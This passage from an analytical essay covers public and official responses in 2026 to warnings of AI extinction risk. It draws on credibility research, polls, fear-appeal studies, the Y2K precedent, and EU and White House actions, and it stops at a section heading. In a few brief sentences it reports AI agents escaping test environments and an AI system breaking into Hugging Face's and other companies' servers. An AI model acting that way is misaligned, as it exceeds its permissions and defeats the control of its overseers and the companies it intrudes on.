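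Readers have to take much of that support on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Amodei had promised in September that Anthropic would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable, but readers cannot tell whether it kept that promise without seeing the redacted passages. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation to get any access.

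Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR employees much the same access to its offices and researchers as its own staff have. Such access could become a good costly signal in Spence's sense, because inspection is more damaging to a company whose records contradict its public statements. The evaluators can check how fast research is moving and how well a monitor works. They may also be able to find out whether Amodei sounds as worried in internal meetings as he does in his essays, though they cannot observe his beliefs directly.

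## Whom the public believes

Most people hear a warning about AI in a headline or a short video, and judge it partly by who is speaking. Very few will read METR's reviews or find out when Anthropic's shares vest. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people judge a message by its source. In September 2026, pollsters asked the public about AI companies, about the danger from AI and, in one case, about whether people who warn of that danger mean what they say.

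### Knowledge, honesty and self-interest

A speaker's credibility depends on whether listeners think the speaker knows the subject and is honest about it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, some students read that an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Immediately afterwards, articles from trusted sources had changed roughly three times as many minds as articles from distrusted ones. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because students tended to separate what they had read from who had written it.

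In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. One is that his background has given him a one-sided picture of the facts, and the other is that he is telling this audience something he doesn't believe. Critics who call AI warners sincere but mistaken have the first suspicion, while those who call the warnings a sales pitch have the second. In the experiment, people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. It persuaded them more if he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, since neither suspicion could then explain his position.

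Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had found something similar in 1966 with a less respectable speaker. Students read an argument by either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

A company head who says his own product may kill people is like the criminal asking for stronger courts, but only if listeners think the warning could hurt his interests. The students in 1966 could easily see that a criminal would want weaker courts. People who hear Dario Amodei have to decide whether fear of AI hurts Anthropic or helps it, and critics have argued about that for years. Jacob Coxon should be easier to believe, since he left before his shares vested. By the same reasoning, listeners should discount reassurance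 from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips AI runs on, although he may still be right.

### Scientists who campaign

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have no AI model to sell, but they want governments to act, and listeners might trust them less for campaigning. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether climate scientists face this risk in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. One of the team describes it in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. In some versions of the post, he only discussed new evidence or the pros and cons of various policies. In others, he called for action in general, for lower emissions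 from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations.

Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for nuclear power. People found him as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he reported evidence, and his campaigning did not noticeably harm the reputation of other scientists. The nuclear result may mean scientists lose credibility when they support unpopular policies, but one example cannot establish that. Conservatives thought less of Wilson whether or not he campaigned.

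The test was mild because participants saw only a single post, not the interview itself, and Wilson was an older white man, which fits the usual picture of a scientist. He also said nothing partisan, and other research has found that scientists who display political loyalties online lose credibility. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017).

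If the result carries over to AI, Hinton can probably ask governments to act without losing much credibility. The result is a poor guide to how people judge Amodei, because Wilson had no company that would gain or lose from the policies he supported.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have rarely tested whom the public believes by giving people the same AI warning from different speakers. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis ran a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know more about such risks. American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about AI as a threat to humanity. More of them named AI as a possible cause of human extinction afterwards than before. But the items differed in argument, length and format as well as speaker, so the study shows that coverage can change people's answers, at least for a few minutes,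 but not which speakers they believe. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments varied the subject of the headlines, not the speaker.

Researchers could easily design a proper test. They could attribute the same warning at random to the head of an AI company, an employee who has resigned, a professor or a campaigner, then ask participants how dangerous they think AI is, how much the speaker knows and whether the speaker means it. If about half of people accept the warning, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two speakers would take about 1,600 people per speaker, or 6,400 for all four, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Telling some participants that the speaker owns shares in an AI company would also show how much a financial interest matters to them.

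### The polls of September 2026

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from opinion polls, which record what people believe but not what made them believe it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of Americans that Public First, a London firm, ran for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll Ipsos ran for Reuters a few days later. Quinnipiac University published its poll results at the end of the month in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

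| Poll of US adults | When | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 people | The risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Public First for Politico | As above | Whether the warners believe their warnings or are marketing AI | About half say they believe them; 26% say marketing |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 people | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |
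| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or none |

The 63% in the Public First poll includes 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That title is too strong, because the majority depends on the moderate group, without which 37% remain. A respondent who agreed with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might reasonably have picked "moderate", but so might someone with no firm opinion who wanted an answer near the middle.

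Quinnipiac asked about concern, and people can be concerned about extinction even if they think it very unlikely, as most are about a house fire. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about loss of control, but when Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that most want to slow AI development but not stop it.

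Concern about AI extends beyond the United States. Public First asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each. Between 55% and 65% of adults in the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. Three in five Britons are not fans of AI companies, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. In an Opinium poll for a London radio station, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*).

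### What people think of the warners' sincerity

The Public First question on motives is the rarest of these, because polls on AI usually measure fear or trust rather than sincerity. The Express Tribune says that respondents were judging AI leaders, whereas Digi24's Romanian article *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says they were judging the staff of AI laboratories. The difference matters because a researcher who posts a personal estimate has less to gain than a chief executive who is about to sell shares.

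In all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than suspected marketing. In France, 49.2% thought that lab employees believed their own warnings and 25.4% suspected marketing, almost the same split as in the US. Suspicion was more common among French people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2% (Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*). In the US, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

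Landymore describes the doubters as a loud minority and writes that the public largely accepts what AI leaders say. But about a quarter of Americans chose neither answer, so the warners have convinced only about half the country that they mean it. The choice was also crude. People who agree with Michael Serazio that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising had to pick one, and people who suspect that the companies want favourable rules had no answer that fitted. Some of them may have chosen marketing as the closest answer, and others may have chosen neither.

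Judging a warner sincere is also different from believing the warning. If 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and about half thought the warners sincere, then roughly 13% or more saw the risk without considering the warners sincere. These people may think the companies are exaggerating a real danger for profit.

### How much people believed before September

Many Americans feared AI before Coxon resigned. In late spring 2026 *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The difference between this figure and September's 63% doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because "likely" is a much stronger word than "moderate risk" and the earlier poll covered registered voters rather than all adults.

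The wording of a question can easily affect poll results more than a change in opinion does. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until someone had proved it safe. The survey ended on 5 October 2025, long before the Hugging Face attack. A year later, in the week when warnings filled the news, Public First found only 48% for a pause. Support is unlikely to have fallen that far in a year that included the attack and those warnings. Public First made people choose between a pause to reduce risk, on the ground that AI is already "good enough", and further development for the sake of significant benefits, which 31% preferred. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it had a reason to choose wording that would increase support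 for a pause.

Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are a better guide. They suggest that opinion had soured well before September:

- Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It had been 40% in 2023, so this was largely a return to an earlier level.
- Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's own daily lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). After the September warnings it was 53%.
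- Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, compared with 36% in August. With a margin of error of three points on each poll, a change that small could be chance.

Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay therefore seem to have had little effect on people's general opinion of AI, even though 69% of Americans told Ipsos they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But none of these repeated questions is about extinction, so a person who already thought that AI would eliminate jobs and harm schools could start to fear for human survival without changing any of their answers.

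In a 2023 YouGov poll, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Because the two polls were more than three years apart, it is impossible to tell from them how much of the rise among liberals happened in September.

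The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that people are influenced by politicians as well as experts. Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, the middle day of Public First's fieldwork. Harris voters in that poll were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk. In a poll that began four days after Trump's post, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The polls used different questions, so Trump may not have caused the wider gap. Finding out would require repeating one of those questions.

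Distrust of the companies also predates the September warnings. In April 2025, only 5% of Americans thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests (Quinnipiac University Poll (2025)), and 54% said they did not know enough to judge. By summer 2026, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. The warnings therefore came from an industry that most Americans already viewed with suspicion.

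### Why people believe warnings from companies they distrust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sample gave both answers. Based on Hovland and Weiss's findings, we might expect people to be less persuaded by a speaker they distrust.

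The puzzle is smaller if distrust is one reason for the fear. When a pilot announces that an engine is making an odd noise, passengers who distrust the airline's mechanics will be more frightened than those who trust them, even if both groups believe the pilot. In a 2000 study of gene technology, Michael Siegrist found that people who trusted the companies and scientists in charge of it saw fewer risks. The Ipsos result fits this pattern, since 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. So does the finding that more people fear what humans will do with AI than what AI will do on its own.

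Quinnipiac's question also did not specify what people might trust the leaders to do. A person can think that Sam Altman is telling the truth about the danger and still not trust him to put safety before profit. Comparing polls suggests that such people are common. If about half of Americans think the warners are sincere and 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders, at least about 24% must think both. This is a rough estimate because the polls used different samples and possibly asked about different warners. Coxon's message was that AI companies are dangerous and not behaving responsibly, and people who distrust the companies already accept the second part.

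Walster's experiment suggests that people may instead believe the companies on this one subject because the admission seems to hurt the companies. The roughly equal numbers in America and France who call the warners sincere are consistent with this. Public First could test the explanation by comparing how much risk people see in AI when they suspect the warners of marketing it and when they don't. If the explanation is right, those who suspect marketing should see much less risk. If they see nearly as much, people's fear is coming from somewhere else.

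Someone who dismisses everything Amodei and Altman say could still find reasons to worry elsewhere. Hinton warned of the danger on the BBC, more than 1,200 AI employees had signed a letter by the end of July, and Hugging Face confirmed that an AI system had broken into its servers. Pollsters have asked about trust in company leaders much more often than about trust in former employees or professors, so the messengers people say they distrust may not be the ones who persuaded them.

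Forgetting the source is a less likely cause. Public First did its polling within a week of Coxon's resignation, whereas the students in Hovland and Weiss's study took up to four weeks to separate claims from sources. In a 2004 review of the research, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín also found that the delayed effect was strongest when people learned the source only after reading the message. In September, every headline began with the news that an insider had spoken out, so readers learned the source first. Forgetting might explain more about the years since 2023, when people could have remembered the idea that AI may kill everyone but forgotten that it came from a company head.

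People may also attend to the argument and ignore the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the subject later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else judged the message by the speaker's likability. The study tested likability rather than honesty, but if the finding applies here, it makes the puzzle harder to explain, because most Americans do not treat AI as an important issue and so should judge warnings by the speakers, whom they distrust.

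Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that opposed calls for new rules, has a simpler explanation. He told Politico that most people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not felt its benefits, and that their fear will fade as they gain experience with it. In every country in the Public First poll except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used AI. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August, as were 48% of daily users. In France, people aged 18 to 24 were the age group most in favor of a pause, at 55.3%, though only 4.8% of them never use AI.

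Many people may hold the belief too loosely to care where it came from. Only 6% of the voters *The Argument* polled in late spring named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction. A person who had to give something up because of a warning would have good reason to ask whether the speaker was honest. Someone who is only answering a pollster can agree with the warning while distrusting the company that gave it and worrying more about other things, such as the price of food.

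## Whether alarm leads to preparation

Soares and Yudkowsky's plan to alarm the public works only if frightened people act on their fear and officials do more than give speeches. Psychologists have studied how people react to frightening messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s. The three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation provide some early evidence of how officials respond.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

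The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and drive others away. She published her theory, the extended parallel process model, in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. As Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person who hears such a message makes two judgements:

1. The person first judges the threat: how bad it is, and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest and do nothing.
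2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the remedy: whether it would work, and whether they could carry it out. Witte calls these beliefs efficacy.

Frightened people try to control the danger if they believe a remedy will work. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen, for example, will put it on. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Some people who call AI warnings a sales pitch may be doing this, though they could still be right that they are being manipulated.

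Witte's "critical point" comes when a threat starts to seem larger than a person's ability to deal with it. Suppose a woman rates her ability to protect herself at 4 out of 7. As her rating of the threat rises from 1 to 4, she takes more and more precautions. At 5, she gives up and tries not to think about it. A campaigner who kept making the message more frightening without offering her a better remedy would eventually cause her to stop taking precautions.

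People who feel safe may not act even when a good remedy is available. In 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they assumed their homes had less radon than average.

Witte suggested that people see new and dreaded technologies, such as nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, as very threatening and hard to protect themselves from. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure citizens that their countries' reactors were safe. But when pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear sites what they wanted to know about, only 11% said the risk of an accident, while 40% said how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% said accident prevention and the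 effects of radioactivity.

An AI that escapes human control is at least as dreaded and unfamiliar as a reactor, so Witte's theory predicts a lot of denial. But the theory fits political dangers badly in one respect. It counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, just as it counts ignoring the danger. If only a government can reduce the danger, protesting may be the most useful thing those people can do.

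### What 248 samples showed

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none at all. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more favourable to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

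Messages that told people they could do something effective had twice the effect of messages that did not (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). Messages were also twice as effective when they recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, as when they recommended a habit. Witte's theory explains the first result well. But frightening messages without a remedy still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired.

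Individual frightening messages can backfire even when such messages work on average. In one small study in the collection, a frightening message meant to get people to seek help for bulimia moved them 0.60 standard deviations in the wrong direction when it lacked a convincing remedy and 1.40 in the right direction when it had one. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a vaccination study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence as a whole. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a review by Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who think that frightening people works only in very rare cases.

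Attitudes also change more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on what people thought about vaccines than on whether they intended to get one. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a frightening message made no difference.

Soares and the moderates disagree about how bluntly to talk about extinction, and the meta-analysis gives little support to either side. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages were about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones. The estimate is imprecise, though, and none of those messages was about the end of humanity.

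### Why health may be a poor guide

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health and 43 did not. The average effect was about the same in both groups, so fear can also persuade people on subjects other than health. The larger problem is that these experiments measured what individuals thought, intended or did, and most of the messages recommended something a person could do alone, such as driving more carefully. None measured whether a government changed its policy. The participants' average age was also only 23, and more than half the samples consisted of university students.

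Sunscreen protects the person who wears it regardless of what others do, but a voter who fears superintelligence and writes to a legislator makes a difference only if many others write too. Suppose a million letters would raise the chance of a good law by ten percentage points. On average, each letter would raise it by one in ten million. A voter who understands this could reasonably conclude that writing is pointless, which Witte would call low efficacy.

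By Witte's reasoning, a warning might move legislators and company heads to act, because they can introduce a bill or delay a model, but leave many voters trying not to think about it. Nobody has tested this for AI. Researchers could give one group a warning about extinction and another group the same warning with a bill to support and a phone number to call, then count how many people in each group call.

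Even when a powerful person is frightened, the fear does not determine what they do. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to keep a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons thought the same film supported their position. A president frightened of AI might likewise slow its development, or speed it up for fear that China will develop powerful AI first.

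### The year 2000 problem

In September 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published a warning in the magazine *Computerworld* under the headline "Doomsday 2000". For decades, programmers had stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory. In 2000, a program calculating the age of a loan made in 1999 would subtract 99 from 0 and get minus 99 years. De Jager and others warned that faults like this could disrupt banks, power supplies and air traffic.

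Companies and governments spent years checking and rewriting software that might fail at the start of the year 2000. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to disclose how ready they were. When the date came, a few systems failed, including some radiation monitors at a Japanese nuclear plant, but there was no disaster.

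Many of the engineers who prepared computers for the year 2000 say little went wrong because of their repairs. Martyn Thomas, who led year-2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, has argued that the danger was real and that the repairs averted it. He had an interest in thinking so, but some evidence supports him. When Chrysler tested one of its car plants by setting the clocks forward, the security system shut down and nobody could get out, according to the company's chairman. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with an uncorrected date fault miscalculated pregnant women's ages in the first months of 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

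The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. Countries that started late or spent little had few serious failures, as did many small firms and schools that had hardly prepared. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, they should have suffered much more. Quiggin thought it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

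His comparison is good evidence against the most frightening predictions, but it exaggerates the waste. The countries that spent least usually depended less on computers, and they could install software that American suppliers had already corrected. Waiting for a failure before making repairs is sensible for a school's timetable but terrible for air traffic control, so each account is probably right about some systems. Nobody can say how much harm the repairs prevented overall, because nobody knows how much would have happened without them.

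If an effort to make AI safe succeeded, people would have the same argument about it. Some would credit the precautions for preventing a catastrophe, and others would say there had never been any danger.

The year 2000 computer bug is an encouraging precedent for AI, but it was an easier problem. Everyone knew the date, and engineers could test a system by changing its clock. A system's owner could repair it without waiting for competitors, and would suffer if it failed. In Witte's terms, the warning came with an effective remedy. People who warn about superintelligence cannot agree on a date or a test, and a company that pays for precautions would mostly be protecting other people.

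### Using AI less

Almost one in four British adults said in an Opinium poll in late September 2026 that they had stopped using AI or cut down because of the warnings, according to LBC. Most had only cut down. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third had stopped or cut down.

These are people's own accounts of what they did and why, and a reason is easier to give when the pollster has mentioned it. In June, 42% of 2,055 British adults already said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Some people who already limited their use may have given Opinium a new reason for doing so.

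By October half of Britons were still using AI every week, according to the headline of YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. That is compatible with Opinium's result, because total use can fall without changing the share of weekly users. Someone who goes from using a chatbot every day to using it twice a week is still a weekly user. An earlier YouGov survey, from December 2025, found that 34% used AI "frequently" and 37% never did, but "frequently" may not mean the same as "weekly". Usage records from the companies would be much better evidence than any of these polls.

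Using a chatbot less is also a weak way to prepare for superintelligence. It may protect a person's privacy, but it reduces the larger danger only if enough customers leave to change what the companies build. Some people may do it mainly to feel less afraid. Many of the Opinium respondents also wanted others to act, with 37% wanting a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards and another 18% wanting development to stop altogether.

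### The European Commission

The European Union was preparing before the September warnings. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the riskiest models must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Late that month, the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, including some Chinese companies. Such a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

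Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Finnish radio and television on 25 August that losing control of AI was one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). Coxon resigned two weeks later, so neither Virkkunen's warning nor the Commission's questions can be a response to Coxon.

When Coxon's post spread, officials in Brussels carried on much as usual. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, called the post ridiculous but thought the panic was a huge opportunity for European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to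 explain why the law exists.

In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen talked about hacking, AI agents that had escaped from their test environments, and the call by company heads for slower progress. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on model testing and early warning. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described this as support for a pause, but she used the word "pace".

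The companies' warnings clearly influenced what von der Leyen said, since she gave them as a reason, but they had much less effect on what the Commission did. The steps she announced were partnerships and a meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also wanted Europe to have more computing power and to use more AI in factories and hospitals. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the invitation to the laboratories just above a promise of "game changing initiatives" for industrial AI.

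Alarm may have helped to produce the AI Act, so the EU's experience doesn't show that alarm is useless. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, and legislators agreed on its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction had appeared earlier that year. The timing suggests that alarm had some influence, but ChatGPT had come out a year before the agreement and would have given legislators a reason to regulate such models even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

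### President Trump and the White House accord

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology executives. They were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is expected to:

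- set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and to keep them from breaking into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry would police itself. When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the company heads "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei and Altman had asked for government rules but got a promise of self-regulation. Huang could sign the accord as easily as they could, even though he had dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as nonsense.

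According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump's position kept shifting, though not steadily in one direction. By 19 November he had stopped dismissing the danger outright but still opposed strict rules. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but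 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

| Official response | Date in 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? | Under way before Coxon's post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August | Yes | Yes |
| Commission's questions to AI companies | Late August | Part of enforcing a binding law | Yes |
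| Von der Leyen's invitation to the laboratories | 16 September | No | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | No | No |
| Order renaming AI | 29 September | No, only federal agencies | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | No | No |

The responses since Coxon's post have all been promises, new bodies or changes in wording. This is weak evidence that alarm doesn't lead to preparation, because laws take time. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and three months would be very fast for Congress to pass a law.

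It is also hard to tell what changed Trump's tone. By the end of September, with an election five weeks away, the president had seen Coxon's post spread and heard the heads of leading companies ask for a slower pace. The news had been full of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Any of these could explain the accord. Drafts or memos from before 8 September would show whether the White House had planned one anyway.

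### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The warnings do not seem to be why they won. Candidates of both parties campaigned mostly on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

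Transformer found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. California and New York already had AI safety laws when Coxon resigned, so those laws did not result from the September alarm. In late September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that cooperation on AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but so far that is also only a promise.

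### Harm done by alarm

Alarm can do harm even when the danger is real. The best evidence on despair comes from research on climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond, as Witte's theory would suggest. The survey cannot separate the effect of frightening messages from that of the warming itself, and it does not show how many people feel this way about AI.

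Fear of AI may lead a few people to threaten or attack others. According to *Wired*, in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said that it was committed to non-violence and that he was no longer a member. One case cannot show that warnings cause violence, and most people who fear AI threaten nobody. But someone who believes that a particular company is about to kill everyone, and that no lawful action can stop it, combines the high threat and low efficacy that Witte thought most dangerous to a campaign. Campaigners can offer frightened people a lawful alternative, such as a petition, a meeting or a bill to support.

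## How changing fashions in prediction affect belief

The AI danger that people talk about most has changed several times since 2023. A speaker who warns of extinction one year, unemployment the next and then extinction again may be following the news or the evidence. He may also have believed in all these dangers from the start and talked about whichever one people asked about.

### From extinction to jobs and back

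In spring 2023 the pause letter and the one-sentence statement made extinction the main subject. The backlash began within weeks, when *Nature* published a call to stop talking about doomsday. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security.

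By early 2026 the prominent warnings were about jobs and hacking. Amodei and Suleyman made their predictions about white-collar work in January and February, and in April Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what hackers might do with it. A newspaper columnist that month called talk of extinction out of date. Five months later extinction was in the news again. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Coxon's supporters included Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe.

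The April column described the fashion correctly but was a poor guide to the next one. Neither fashion is evidence about the danger. The median AI researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction or something equally bad was the same in 2016 and 2023, although an idea the public had hardly heard of in 2016 had become hard to avoid by 2023.

The dangers are also more closely connected than they appear in headlines. An AI that could do most office work could probably do much of the research needed to build better AI, and many forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive that way. Someone who moves from warning about job losses to warning about extinction may therefore be drawing a further conclusion from the same forecast.

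### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

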